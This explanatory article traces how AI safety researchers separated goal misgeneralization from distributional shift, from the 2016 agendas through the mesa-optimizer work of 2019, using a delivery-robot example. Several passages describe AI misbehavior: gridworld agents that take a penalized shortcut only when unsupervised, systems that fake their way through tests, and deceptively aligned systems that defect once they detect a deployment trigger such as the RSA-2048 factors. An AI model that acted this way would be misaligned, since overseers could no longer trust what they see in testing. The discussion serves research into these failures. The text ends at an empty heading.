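# How goal misgeneralization was separated from distributional shift in AI safety

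## Background: training, distributional shift and two ways to fail

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system, used in conditions unlike those of its training, stays competent but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Distributional shift is an older and broader idea that refers to any difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing unintended harm, at first treated failures under distributional shift as one problem, a lack of robustness. Between 2019 and 2022, some of them named goal misgeneralization and defined it as a separate problem. Other researchers have doubted that the distinction is worth making or can be made cleanly.

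### How training shapes behavior

Most of the argument concerns reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries out actions and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard formal description, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after the system acts, and a reward function that assigns a number to each pair of state and action. A policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. The reward is therefore the training objective. Other kinds of machine learning use a loss instead, which training reduces.

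Suppose designers train a delivery robot in an office building with one long corridor, and the mail room is always at the end of it. The scoring is the same as in Leike and colleagues' test environments, with 50 points for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, minus one point for every time step, and a limit of 100 steps. Driving down the corridor takes 20 steps, so a good run earns 50 − 20 = 30 points. Early in training the robot spins around and hits walls, and most episodes end at −100. A few happen to end in the mail room, and the learning algorithm makes the actions in those episodes more likely. After enough episodes the robot drives down the corridor and into the mail room every time.

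The training record fits equally well whether the robot has learned to go to the mail room, as its designers would say, or to go to the end of the corridor. Either way, it would earn the same 30 points in every episode.

Learning from examples can leave open how a system will behave on new data. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe this using a family of functions $f_\theta$, one for each setting $\theta$ of a neural network's adjustable parameters. Training searches for a setting with a high score $s(f_\theta, D_{train})$ on the training data. Two settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, may both score well on $D_{train}$ but behave differently on $D_{test}$, the data the system meets later. In the extreme case, $f_{\theta_1}(x) = f_{\theta_2}(x)$ for every $x$ in the training data, so the two scores are equal and further training on the same data cannot favor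 one over the other. Which function training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (the kinds of solution its architecture and learning algorithm tend to find) and on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples in which training doesn't distinguish the intended goal from another one. In the first, a system learns to find its way through mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" produce the same behavior until the system meets a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. In the second, pressing a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and the reward depends only on the lamp. This case is more awkward because the training data do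 show which goal is rewarded, since the reward arrives with the light and not with the press. Training still can't separate the two goals, because it selects on what a system does, and a system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light both press the button as often as they can.

The end of the corridor, red objects and the button are all proxies. A proxy matches the training objective during training but may stop matching it later. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) lists some circumstances that make a system more likely to learn a proxy, such as when the proxy is simpler than the true reward or gives feedback more often. The end of the corridor would be a simpler goal than the mail room, because the robot can drive until the corridor stops without recognizing a mail room.

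### Distributional shift and robustness

A distribution describes how often each kind of situation comes up. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses $p_0$ for the distribution in training and $p^*$ for the distribution at test. Distributional shift means that $p_0$ and $p^*$ differ. For the robot, $p_0$ contains only buildings with the mail room at the end of a corridor, so a building with its mail room by the entrance is outside the training distribution, or out-of-distribution (OOD).

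Robustness is how well a system keeps performing, by its training objective, under distributional shift. Amodei and colleagues ask for slightly more. They want the system to do well often on $p^*$ and to detect when it is doing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a human. By their standard, a delivery robot that stopped in an unfamiliar lobby and called for help would have handled the shift reasonably well, even if it didn't deliver the mail.

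Distributional shift can have several causes. Koch and colleagues mention robots that learn in simulation and then operate under slightly different physics in the real world, and a factory controller that trains on episodes of fixed length and then runs without end while conditions drift. They also give a less obvious example, in which a system learning a video game causes its own shift by getting good enough to reach parts of the game it has never seen.

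The term "distributional shift" has kept its meaning. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits the 2017 test environments and describes it as training in one configuration and testing in a shifted variant, such as one with moved obstacles. The paper still lists the problem under robustness.

### Two failures in a new building

Now the designers move the robot to a second building. The corridor is again 20 steps long, but the mail room is on the left, five steps from the entrance. A robot that had learned to go to the mail room would earn 50 − 5 = 45 points.

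Suppose the new building has glass partitions, which the robot has never encountered. It cannot make sense of them and bumps into walls until the episode ends, scoring −100. Or suppose it copes well with the glass. It steers around a cleaning cart, passes the open door of the mail room, drives to the end of the corridor and waits there until the episode ends, again scoring −100.

Both runs therefore get the same score on the training objective, although anyone watching would see two very different failures. The robot lost its competence in the first run, but in the second it was still competent and went to the wrong place.

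*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines two ways a policy can fail out of distribution. In capability misgeneralization, the policy acts incompetently. In goal misgeneralization, its behavior competently advances a high-level goal, but not the intended one.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization more strictly. In the new setting, the system must have the capabilities it would need for the intended goal, and its behavior must not fit that goal but must fit some other one. They provisionally define a system as capable of a task if a little tuning, compared with learning the task from scratch, is enough to make it do the task well. If a little extra training would get the robot to turn left into the mail room, then its drive to the end of the corridor was goal misgeneralization. If the robot cannot make out doors in the new building at all, Shah and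 colleagues would class the failure as one of capability, however well it drove.

A system's "goal" here means its behavioral objective, which is the goal it appears to pursue, judging by what it does. Koch and colleagues ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behavior, and they don't assume that the goal is explicitly represented inside the system. For example, "it heads for the end of the corridor" is a good prediction of what the second robot will do in a third building, but no description that short predicts what the robot that bumps into walls will do.

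An earlier version of the idea appears in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). The paper uses the term "reward-result gap" for the difference between the reward a system received in training and the reward function it seems to be optimizing, which an observer could in principle infer from its behavior (inverse reinforcement learning). The term is much broader than goal misgeneralization. The causes the paper lists include stalled training, rewards that come too rarely and distributional shift, so the term would cover both of the robot's failures.

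Hubinger and colleagues studied a narrower case, the mesa-optimizer, which is a trained model that itself searches for actions that score well on an internal objective. They call a match between that objective and the training objective "inner alignment". A mesa-optimizer is "pseudo-aligned" if the two objectives agree on the training data but not elsewhere. A delivery robot would be pseudo-aligned if it had learned to compare possible routes and pick whichever ended nearest the end of the corridor. A robot that had only driving reflexes and did no such search could take the same path. Evan Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) therefore also uses a wider term, objective robustness, which means still pursuing the training objective under distributional shift, with or without internal search. Its counterpart, capability robustness, means remaining competent at whatever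 goal the system pursues.

### A robot with the wrong reward

A robot could also end up parked at the end of a corridor because its designers rewarded it for going there. Suppose they had given it the 50 points for reaching a floor sensor at the end of the corridor, because a sensor in the mail room was harder to wire up. In the first building, nobody would notice the difference. In the second, the robot would pass the mail room, reach the sensor and collect 50 − 20 = 30 points.

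This robot takes the same path as the robot with the right reward and the wrong goal, but it scores 30 instead of −100. Its failure is an example of reward misspecification, in which the training objective itself rewards behavior that the designers do not want. Koch and colleagues made the same distinction when they revised their paper in 2022. A model with a misspecified reward does something unintended and still scores highly on the reward function, whereas a model whose goal has misgeneralized scores poorly because it is pursuing something else. They added that the two can produce similar failures when the designer specifies a proxy that works in training but fails afterwards, as with the floor sensor.

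More often, a wrong reward becomes apparent without any change of building. If the robot earned points each time it crossed the mail room's threshold, it might learn to roll back and forth across it all day. Leike and colleagues built a similar flaw into a small boat race. The boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, and stepping back and forth on a single tile earns as many points as sailing the course.

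"AI Safety Gridworlds" also gives a rule for sorting such cases. Each of its environments has a reward function, which the system observes, and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers want. The paper calls a case a specification problem if the two functions differ and a robustness problem if they are identical. By that rule, the robot with the floor sensor has a specification problem. The robot that bumps into walls and the robot that drives skilfully to the wrong place both have a robustness problem, and the rule does not distinguish between them.

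The obvious repair for the floor sensor is to move it. When the robot has the right reward but the wrong goal, there is no mistake in the reward to correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both failures can occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system also generalizes badly from it.

### What is in dispute

Both sides accept that the robot at the end of the corridor has failed out of distribution. In *2-D Robustness* (2019), Vladimir Mikulik argued for separating lost competence from wrong goals, but wrote, "Both of these are failures of robustness". Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralization "a strict subset of generalization failures". *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, presented it as one of "two ways to fail out-of-distribution". The two sides disagree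 about whether goal misgeneralization deserves its own name, definition and research.

A new term is useful only if it picks out something that existing terms miss, and machine learning already had terms for systems that latch onto the wrong feature of their training data. Some readers also doubted that there was a clear divide between capability robustness and objective robustness. In a comment on Hubinger's terminology, the writer of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, expected performance to rise smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, and so preferred not to separate the two as much as Hubinger had.

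The distinction seems to matter most for deciding what research to do. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a policy that plans using two learned models, one of how the world responds to actions and one of which outcomes are good. Improving the first model should reduce capability misgeneralization. But if the second is systematically wrong, improving the first could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the policy would pursue the wrong goal more competently. For example, a better map of the new building would help the robot that bumps into walls, but it would also help the robot with the wrong goal get past the mail room faster.

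If that is typical, general work on robustness will not fix wrong goals and may make them worse. But some general methods might help with both kinds of failure. Koch and colleagues suggested in their revision that existing techniques for learning predictors that hold across diverse training environments could help a model learn the true cause of its reward. For the delivery robot, this would mean training in many buildings, with the mail room in a different place in each. Training in many buildings is also roughly how an engineer would address the problem with the glass.

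### Names used from 2016 to 2022

| Year | Term | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | robustness to distributional shift | Amodei and colleagues |
| 2017 | robustness problem | Leike and colleagues |
| 2018 | reward-result gap | *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* |
| 2019 | inner alignment; pseudo-alignment | Hubinger and colleagues |
| 2019 | 2-D robustness | *2-D Robustness* |
| 2020 | objective robustness; capability robustness | *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* |
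| 2021 | objective robustness failure | Koch and colleagues |
| 2022 | goal misgeneralization | Shah and colleagues; Langosco and colleagues |
| 2022 | capability misgeneralization | *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* |

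## The single-problem view: distributional shift in the safety agendas of 2016 to 2018

In 2016, two groups of researchers published lists of open problems in AI safety, each with a single entry for systems that meet situations unlike those in training. Neither group divided that entry to separate losing competence from pursuing the wrong goal. DeepMind researchers also kept a single category of robustness problems when they built test environments in 2017 and when they sorted the field's problems in 2018. Several passages in these works come close to describing a system that stays competent but pursues the wrong goal, and there was a good case for handling that problem together with other failures under distributional shift.

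### Sorting accidents by where the fault lies

Amodei and colleagues defined accidents as cases where a designer has one task in mind but the system produces harmful and unexpected results. They sorted five problems by where in the design process something goes wrong, and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

The designers may write down the wrong objective. If they reward the robot only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in the way, which is a negative side effect. If they reward it for achieving a mess-free environment, it might disable its own vision so that it finds no messes, which is reward hacking.

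Or the designers may know what they want but be unable to check often whether they are getting it. The robot should throw out candy wrappers and put stray cellphones aside, but it can't ask around the office about every object it picks up. Amodei and colleagues call this problem scalable oversight.

The remaining two problems, safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift, can arise even when the objective is correct. The system would behave properly if it had perfect beliefs, but it has learned from too little or badly chosen data, or its model is too simple for the task. Safe exploration means, for example, that a robot experimenting with mopping should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which compares three of the problems with real-world cases, still starts from this classification.

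"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates distributional shift with a cleaning robot. Harsh cleaning materials that work well on factory floors could do a lot of harm in an office. The robot might also try to wash an office pet with soap because it has never seen one before. The paper also gives a first-hand example from speech recognition, where systems trained on clean recordings did very badly on noisy ones but were still highly confident in their answers.

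Amodei and colleagues seem to have worried more about this misplaced confidence than about the errors themselves. A classifier could give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody flags the case for a doctor. An agent could overload a power grid because it assigns high confidence to a regional power shortage that doesn't exist. Safety checks don't necessarily help, since a check that relies on a trained model, for example to detect whether a route is clear, can also fail silently when the data change.

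In this scheme, the delivery robot with the right reward and the wrong goal would go under distributional shift, since its designers made no mistake in the objective. But it fits imperfectly, because the category is for systems that would behave correctly if they had perfect beliefs. This robot could have a perfect map of the second building, with the mail room marked on it, and still drive to the end of the corridor. The robot would fit better if "the reward is for reaching the mail room" counted as one of the beliefs, because its failure would then come from a false belief about what its designers reward. That works for a system that uses such a belief when it acts, but a trained policy need not have one.

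The pet example can also be read in two ways. A robot that is very good at washing may wash a cat because it mistakes the cat for a dirty rug, which is a failure of perception. Or it may recognize an animal and wash it anyway because it has learned to wash whatever is dirty, which looks much more like goal misgeneralization. Amodei and colleagues did not say which they had in mind. They did not need to for their purposes, because either robot would have done no harm if it had noticed that the cat was something new and asked a human.

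"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came closest to separating goal misgeneralization from distributional shift in a footnote on hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent delegates work to sub-agents and rewards them with its own signal. The footnote says designers may find that "subagents take actions that don't serve top-level agent's real goals", much as humans may worry about the top-level agent. It calls the analogy intriguing but doesn't develop it. The analogy doesn't quite match goal misgeneralization, because the top-level agent's signal may be wrong, in which case the sub-agent has a misspecified reward. Still, the footnote describes a learned system that pursues something other than the goal of the system directing it.

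### The remedies proposed in 2016

Amodei and colleagues assumed that designers have plenty of labeled data (inputs paired with their correct outputs) from the training distribution $p_0$, but little or none from the deployment distribution $p^*$. Most of the remedies they reviewed compensate for the missing labels.

If the designers are willing to assume that the correct output for any given input stays the same, and only the frequency of the inputs changes, they can write

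$$p_0(y|x) = p^*(y|x),$$

where $x$ is the input and $y$ the output. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The designers can then give each training example the weight $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$. Suppose that noisy recordings make up 10% of a speech system's training data but 50% of what it hears in use. Each noisy recording then counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times, and each clean one counts 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56 times. If only 1% of the training recordings were noisy, each would count 50 times, and a handful of recordings would dominate the result. The estimate therefore becomes very unreliable unless the two distributions are close together. Nor can the designers test the assumption without labels from $p^*$, so the method itself can fail silently. For the delivery robot it is no use at all, because no building in its training has the mail room anywhere else and so there is nothing to reweight.

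A different approach is to choose a family of models broad enough to contain the true one, so that a single best model serves for both distributions. But nature is often too complicated for any model in the family to capture. Amodei and colleagues point out that even if the family included every possible computer program, a finite amount of data would limit learning to programs up to a certain length.

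Economists have long used models that are only partly specified. In the linear model $y = \langle w^*, x \rangle + v$, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise $v$. If the noise averages zero for every input, $E[v|x] = 0$, then the weights $w^*$ minimize the squared error however the distribution of inputs changes, without further assumptions about the noise. A related idea, unsupervised risk estimation, is to estimate from unlabeled data how often a model is wrong. This might be possible even when the new data look nothing like the old, since the method would only have to detect that the risk is high. But it depends on assumptions of its own, such as that certain errors are independent.

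The designers could also train on many distributions and hope that a model that handles all of them will handle a new one. One of the paper's authors had found this to work in speech recognition. Amodei and colleagues added that designers should test the model on distributions very different from the training ones, and that the model should still be able to recognize when an input is too unfamiliar for it to predict well.

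Once a system has detected a shift, it has to respond. It can ask a human, though it may not know what to ask and there may not be time. It can fall back on a conservative policy. An agent that can move around can also go closer to a speaker it can't hear, or try a risky chemical reaction in a controlled environment first. Amodei's group thought that reinforcement learning systems of the time took few steps like these. As a first project, they suggested a speech system whose confidence would match its accuracy on noisy and accented speech, without getting worse on the original data.

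Some of these remedies would address wrong goals better than others. Varied training and asking for help would be useful for the delivery robot. The statistical methods mostly concern predictions, so they would help only if someone first framed the choice of goal as a prediction problem.

### Ambiguous training data

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went some way towards separating goal misgeneralization from distributional shift. It proposed eight research topics. The first, "inductive ambiguity identification", aims for a system that notices when its training data leave the right answer open and tells its users.

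They explained it with an old parable about a neural network that the US Army supposedly built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did suspiciously well. Its builders eventually found that every photograph of a Soviet tank was taken on a sunny day and every photograph of an American tank on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The machine learning researcher Tom Dietterich told them a similar story from his own laboratory, where a classifier identified insects by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides, which varied with the day the slide was made.

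Taylor and colleagues did not expect a classifier to guess correctly that tanks matter and brightness does not. They wanted it to notice that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and to ask. One formal model of such a learner is KWIK, short for "knows what it knows", which works roughly as follows:

1. The learner keeps a list of every hypothesis that still fits its training data. For the tanks, the list might include "the user cares about tank type" and "the user cares about brightness".
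2. When a new picture arrives, it checks what each hypothesis implies. Both hypotheses classify a Soviet tank in sunshine as Soviet, so the learner gives that answer.
3. For an American tank in sunshine the hypotheses disagree. The learner outputs a special symbol, ⊥, and a human supplies the label.
4. The label rules out the brightness hypothesis, and the learner carries on with a shorter list.

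Under certain conditions, a KWIK learner makes no critical errors and requests help only a limited number of times. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees this strong because a single mistake by a very capable system could be catastrophic. They judged another method, conformal prediction, insufficient because it only guarantees a set of answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time.

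The hypotheses in the example are about what the user cares about, so KWIK treats an ambiguous goal just as it treats an ambiguous picture. A delivery robot built this way would have both "go to the mail room" and "go to the end of the corridor" among its hypotheses. In the second building, it would reach the mail room after five steps, find that the two hypotheses disagreed about whether to go in, and stop to ask. This is perhaps the best argument for the single-problem view. If the difficulty is that the training data fit more than one answer, it need not matter whether the answers are labels or goals.

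Taylor and colleagues compared their topic with Amodei's robustness to distributional shift and concluded that "the underlying technical challenge is the same". Their topic also included cases in which the training data do not determine the correct reward function, which Amodei's group had placed under scalable oversight. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk for a general audience, listed six potential problems and gave a technical treatment of only this one.

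They also considered wrong goals. In their second topic, on imitating humans, they asked how anyone could be confident that a system had learned what people really want, rather than a "superficially similar set of goals" that differs from it in cases nobody has discovered yet. This nearly describes the delivery robot. They first replied that ambiguity identification "can help here, by limiting the agent's autonomy". They then considered going further and making "consult a human operator" the system's whole objective.

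Their fourth topic includes another version of this case. Suppose designers want a system to put food in a room, and they train it with a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button whenever there is food. A system that could make something with the look and weight of a sandwich would satisfy all three, and the training data fit that strategy as well as they fit providing real food. Taylor and colleagues doubted that better sensors would keep up with very capable systems, and wanted ways to make a system learn a goal about the room itself. They connected this topic with reward hacking. So a system that learns the wrong goal from data that also fit the right one could fall under at least two topics in MIRI's agenda, depending on whether one blamed the ambiguity of the data or the use of sensors to define the goal.

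The KWIK solution's weakness is its reliance on a list of hypotheses. In 2016 researchers had efficient KWIK algorithms only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the useful guarantees require that one of the hypotheses is correct. Ordinary training produces a single neural network rather than a list, so a robot that has learned to go to the end of the corridor has no other hypothesis that could give a different answer. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that neural networks do not identify ambiguities by default and are notoriously overconfident, which is a large part of why they wanted the research.

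### The lava world

Leike and colleagues turned the discussion into experiments. Their environments are grids of at most ten cells by ten, in which an agent moves one cell at a time. Four of the nine environments test robustness, so their reward matches the hidden measure of what the designers want. One of these four, the lava world, tests distributional shift.

The agent has to reach a goal cell without stepping into a lake of lava, which it can cross by a bridge. It trains on only one version of the lake, and in the test the bridge has moved up or down by one cell at random. Leike and colleagues deliberately used a single training version, because an agent that had practiced on many would hardly be generalizing when it met another. They thought an agent could succeed either by looking where the lava is and steering around it, or by learning a route that stays as far as possible from the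 lava in the training version, which would leave some room for error.

"AI Safety Gridworlds" trained two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. It used 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of runs, since A2C in particular was unstable. Reaching the goal was worth 50 points, but in the shifted world Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the entire episode.

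Leike and colleagues called this behavior erratic, and it does look like lost competence. But the lava world could hardly have revealed a wrong goal, because the bridge moves and the goal cell does not. An agent that had learned to head for the corner where the goal sits would score as well as one that had learned to head for the goal itself. The experimenters would have had to move the goal to tell the two apart.

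The paper's rule makes the delivery robot's wrong goal a robustness problem, which is hard to reconcile with the argument Leike and colleagues gave for putting specification problems first. They wrote that robustness problems tend to correct themselves, since an agent has an incentive to become more robust if doing so would earn it more reward. A faulty reward gives no such incentive. The argument is convincing for an agent that is trying to get reward, or for one that is still training, since low scores in the new building would gradually change the behavior of an agent in training. It fails for a robot that has finished training and whose goal is the end of the corridor, because that robot has no reason to do anything but wait there, even though waiting loses it reward.

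The same paper describes a case of competent misbehavior after a shift but classifies it as a specification problem. Leike and colleagues observed that a test environment usually differs noticeably from the one where a system will be deployed, so a capable agent "could learn to 'fake' its way through tests" and change its behavior afterwards. They compared this with diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. In the grid version, a supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut across a yellow tile only when the supervisor is there. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent.

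This counts as a specification problem because the reward, by design, omits the penalty in unsupervised episodes, while the hidden measure always includes it. If the reward had included the penalty in every episode and an agent had still learned to take the shortcut when unobserved, the same rule would have made it a robustness problem.

### Performance lost under shift as one quantity

The lava results show what researchers gained by treating robustness as a single quantity. Let $J_p(\pi)$ be the average total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on the distribution $p$. The performance lost under shift is then

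$$J_{p_0}(\pi) - J_{p^*}(\pi).$$

For the delivery robot, this comes to 30 − (−100) = 130 points, whether it bumps into glass or waits at the end of the corridor.

Anyone with a reward function and two environments can calculate this number without deciding what the agent is trying to do. This was an advantage in 2017, because two observers might well disagree about what an agent wants when it runs into lava, but both would calculate the same value, −72.5. The number also makes it possible to compare very different algorithms and remedies. If one researcher improves an agent's perception and another varies its training, both can report how much of the loss they removed.

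Treating distributional shift as a single problem also gave AI safety a lot of existing work to draw on. Amodei and colleagues could point to research on anomaly detection, transfer learning and hypothesis testing, and Leike and colleagues to methods from robust control engineering. None of that work requires a theory of goals. Amodei and colleagues also described an ideal that fits a single measure of performance well, in which each machine learning system would come with a contract stating the conditions under which it performs acceptably. Most systems had only a very brittle contract, which held if the conditions in use were identical to those in training.

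The single-problem view also appeals to someone responsible for a power grid. Before an accident, nobody knows whether an AI system will fail through incompetence or by pursuing the wrong goal, and in both cases the sensible precaution is to detect the unfamiliar situation and act cautiously. Benjamin Plaut, of the University of California, Berkeley, still argues along these lines in his research agenda. He attributes many safety failures to incorrect behavior under distributional shift, considers shift inevitable in general settings, and doubts that any reward function designed or learned in advance could be correct everywhere. He asks how an agent can detect that it is in an unfamiliar situation and how it should then behave.

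The single measure fits this precaution less well than one might expect. Under the suite's usual scoring, an agent that stood still in the lava world for all 100 steps would get −100, which is lower than either algorithm scored by moving about clumsily. Leike and colleagues warned that an agent that does nothing, and is therefore safe, can score lower than one that reaches its goal unsafely. A score for reward earned also covers only half of what Amodei's group had asked for, since they wanted the system to detect when it was performing badly as well. And the size of the loss doesn't show its cause, or whether a failure is harmless or malign, a distinction that others were already beginning to draw.

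### Specification, robustness and assurance

In 2018, Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind sorted safety problems into three categories. Specification means defining the purpose of a system, robustness means keeping it within safe limits when conditions change or someone interferes, and assurance means monitoring and controlling it while it runs. The scheme spread beyond machine learning. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, published separate introductory briefs on specification and robustness, and *The Governance Misspecification Problem* applies the idea of specification to writing legal rules.

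The 2018 scheme went further than the gridworlds by dividing specification into three levels. The ideal specification is a hypothetical perfect description of what the designers want. The design specification is the objective they actually give the system, such as a reward function. The revealed specification is the objective an observer would infer from the system's behavior. For the delivery robot, the goal is the mail room in both the ideal and design specifications, but the end of the corridor in the revealed specification.

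By 2018 DeepMind had a term, the "revealed specification," for what the robot appears to pursue, as distinct from what its designers rewarded. It classed a gap between the design and revealed specifications as an "emergent" specification problem, which would take the robot out of the robustness category, where the 2017 rule had put it. But the robot also fits under robustness, because its reward is correct and it goes wrong only when the building changes. The revealed specification is also a very broad concept, like the reward-result gap of the same year. An observer can find some objective to fit almost any behavior, including bumping into walls, and the definition doesn't require the system to be competent.

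How a failure is classified affects which remedy looks appropriate. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* cites both the gridworlds and the 2018 scheme to support a plan to avoid specification problems by learning users' intentions from data. That could help the robot with the floor sensor, but it would do little for the robot with the wrong goal, because its reward is already right. More varied training might help the second robot, as might an operator who saw it pass the mail room and intervened.

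## The two-problem view: why capabilities and objectives were separated from 2018 to 2020

While DeepMind was sorting safety problems by specification and robustness, some researchers had begun to sort failures by whether the system stayed competent. Vladimir Mikulik made the best-known case for this split in *2-D Robustness* in August 2019. He matched his two kinds of failure to the "benign" and "malign" failures in alignment researcher Paul Christiano's February 2018 essay, "Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance".

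### Benign and malign failures

Christiano wanted to know how designers could be sure a system would never fail catastrophically, even on inputs they had not foreseen. He thought ruling out every failure was neither possible nor necessary, so he looked for a narrower target.

In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it doesn't know how to handle and performs poorly. It may act erratically, or an attacker may exploit the weakness. In a malign failure, the system still behaves intelligently but pursues an unintended goal. Christiano thought benign failures can contribute to a disaster when the stakes are high. But they don't push the world in any particular direction, whereas malign failures consistently favor the system's goals over human values.

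He also expected malign failures to be easier to prevent, because the intelligent machinery behind them must already be running during training. A model becomes intelligent only because intelligence helps it score well in training, so training wouldn't make a part of the model intelligent if that part never did anything. Someone with good enough tools for looking inside the model could therefore find the machinery before it caused misbehavior, without having to guess which situation would set it off.

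The mechanism that steers the delivery robot to the end of the corridor operates in every training episode, so an inspector could in principle find it before the robot left the first building. But inspecting the robot there would reveal little about how it will handle glass partitions it has never encountered. If Christiano was right, inspection would work much better on wrong goals than on lost competence, which is a good practical reason to separate the two. He warned that the argument was subtle and easy to get wrong, and the tools it called for did not exist.

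Christiano also didn't think the line between the two was always clear. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants, then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies that prediction. A small error in the prediction is ordinary incompetence, but it means the search strongly optimizes for something the person doesn't want. Christiano hoped that designing systems to accept correction would make the line clearer, though he called this hope highly speculative.

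### What to achieve and how to achieve it

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (November 2018) separates goals from skills differently. People give feedback on an agent's behavior, a reward model uses the feedback to learn what they want, and the agent learns how to get it. One claimed advantage is that anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimizing for.

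That would follow only if agents always acquired the goal their reward describes. The paper's own reward-result gap is a reason to doubt that they do. Even with a correct reward, an agent may never find the best policy, and some learners that are provably optimal in a technical sense fail to find it because they explore too little.

There is also a brief passage on distributional shift that comes close to the later split. A shift can make the agent's policy useless, but further training can sometimes recover it if the reward model still works. The problem is more severe if the reward model itself has stopped working. Lost capabilities are therefore easier to repair than a lost objective. But the objective in this setup is held in a separate reward model that designers can consult and correct, whereas a delivery robot deployed in another building after training has no such model.

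### Learned optimizers

In June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues isolated one cause of the gap between reward and result. They distinguished having a purpose from pursuing a goal. People designed bottle caps to keep water in bottles, but a bottle cap does not search for ways to do that. Most image classifiers do not search either. A mesa-optimizer does search, and its mesa-objective is the standard it uses to compare plans.

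Programmers write the training objective, but training finds the mesa-objective, which only has to produce good results on the training data. After training, the system computes its actions from the mesa-objective alone, so Hubinger and colleagues expected its behavior under distributional shift to follow the mesa-objective more reliably than the training objective. Their argument gave a reason, missing from the agendas of 2016, to expect some systems to act coherently in unfamiliar conditions while pursuing the wrong objective.

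The paper's main illustration was human evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, and produced brains that can plan. Those brains work very well in conditions that did not exist when they evolved, such as cities, but people use them to pursue their own goals and may decide not to have children. The paper presents this as an evocative analogy that would not hold up under intense scrutiny.

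"Risks from Learned Optimization" treats pseudo-alignment as a robustness failure, since a pseudo-aligned mesa-optimizer isn't robust by the standard definition. The paper adds a description of how such a system fails, in which "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". It mentions the other possibility, that the agent in the maze with red doors fails to generalize at all, only in a footnote.

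"Risks from Learned Optimization" leaves only the unintended appearance of a mesa-optimizer outside robustness, since a system can learn to search without failing at anything. If the training objective is only a rough measure of what people want, designers may still prefer a system that does no open-ended search, because one that does might pursue its objective to extremes.

#### Varied training

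The paper's simplest mathematical model has an awkward consequence for anyone who hopes to treat wrong goals and lost competence with the same remedy. Suppose training contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. The learning algorithm has $P$ bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. It can build a system that does $x$ bits of searching for itself whenever it meets a situation, at a cost of $f(x)$, and spend the rest on tuning the system's responses to each kind of situation in advance. Each kind then gets a total of

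$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Training should favor whichever $x$ makes this largest. If each bit of search takes ten bits to build and there are only two kinds of situation, an extra bit of search adds one bit and subtracts 10/2 = 5, so pure tuning is better. With 100 kinds of situation, it subtracts only 10/100 = 0.1, so search is better.

So training on many different environments, which Amodei and colleagues had recommended for distributional shift, may also make mesa-optimizers more likely. Hubinger and colleagues say this argument rests on a toy model with many questionable assumptions. But varied training also makes it harder for a proxy to keep matching the reward, and they cite a proposal to sample a range of environments to find out what an agent's objective is. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

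#### Shift as a trigger

The most worrying case in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is "deceptive alignment", in which a mesa-optimizer has a goal that extends beyond the current training episode, has worked out what training rewards, and expects that training will eventually stop changing it. Such a system could serve its own goal best by scoring well until then. It would have an incentive to look for signs that training was over, and any such sign is a distributional shift.

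The sign might be a large change, such as the move from a simulator to the real world, or a small detail, such as a number. For instance, a system might wait until it saw the factors of RSA-2048, which its designers could not fake in training because the number is too large for them to factor. Designers could try to remove every detectable difference between training and use, but then they could never give the system a truly new problem. Even that might not be enough, because in one example in the paper, a system that cannot tell which episode it is in best achieves its own goal by defecting at random with a probability of about 0.61.

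Hubinger and colleagues concluded that the underlying problem in such cases is the failure to align the system, not the distributional shift. Something similar is true of the much simpler delivery robot. Glass partitions cause the first robot's trouble in the sense that it would drive well without them. Moving the mail room, however, only reveals a wrong goal that the second robot has had since training.

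### When the reward is correct

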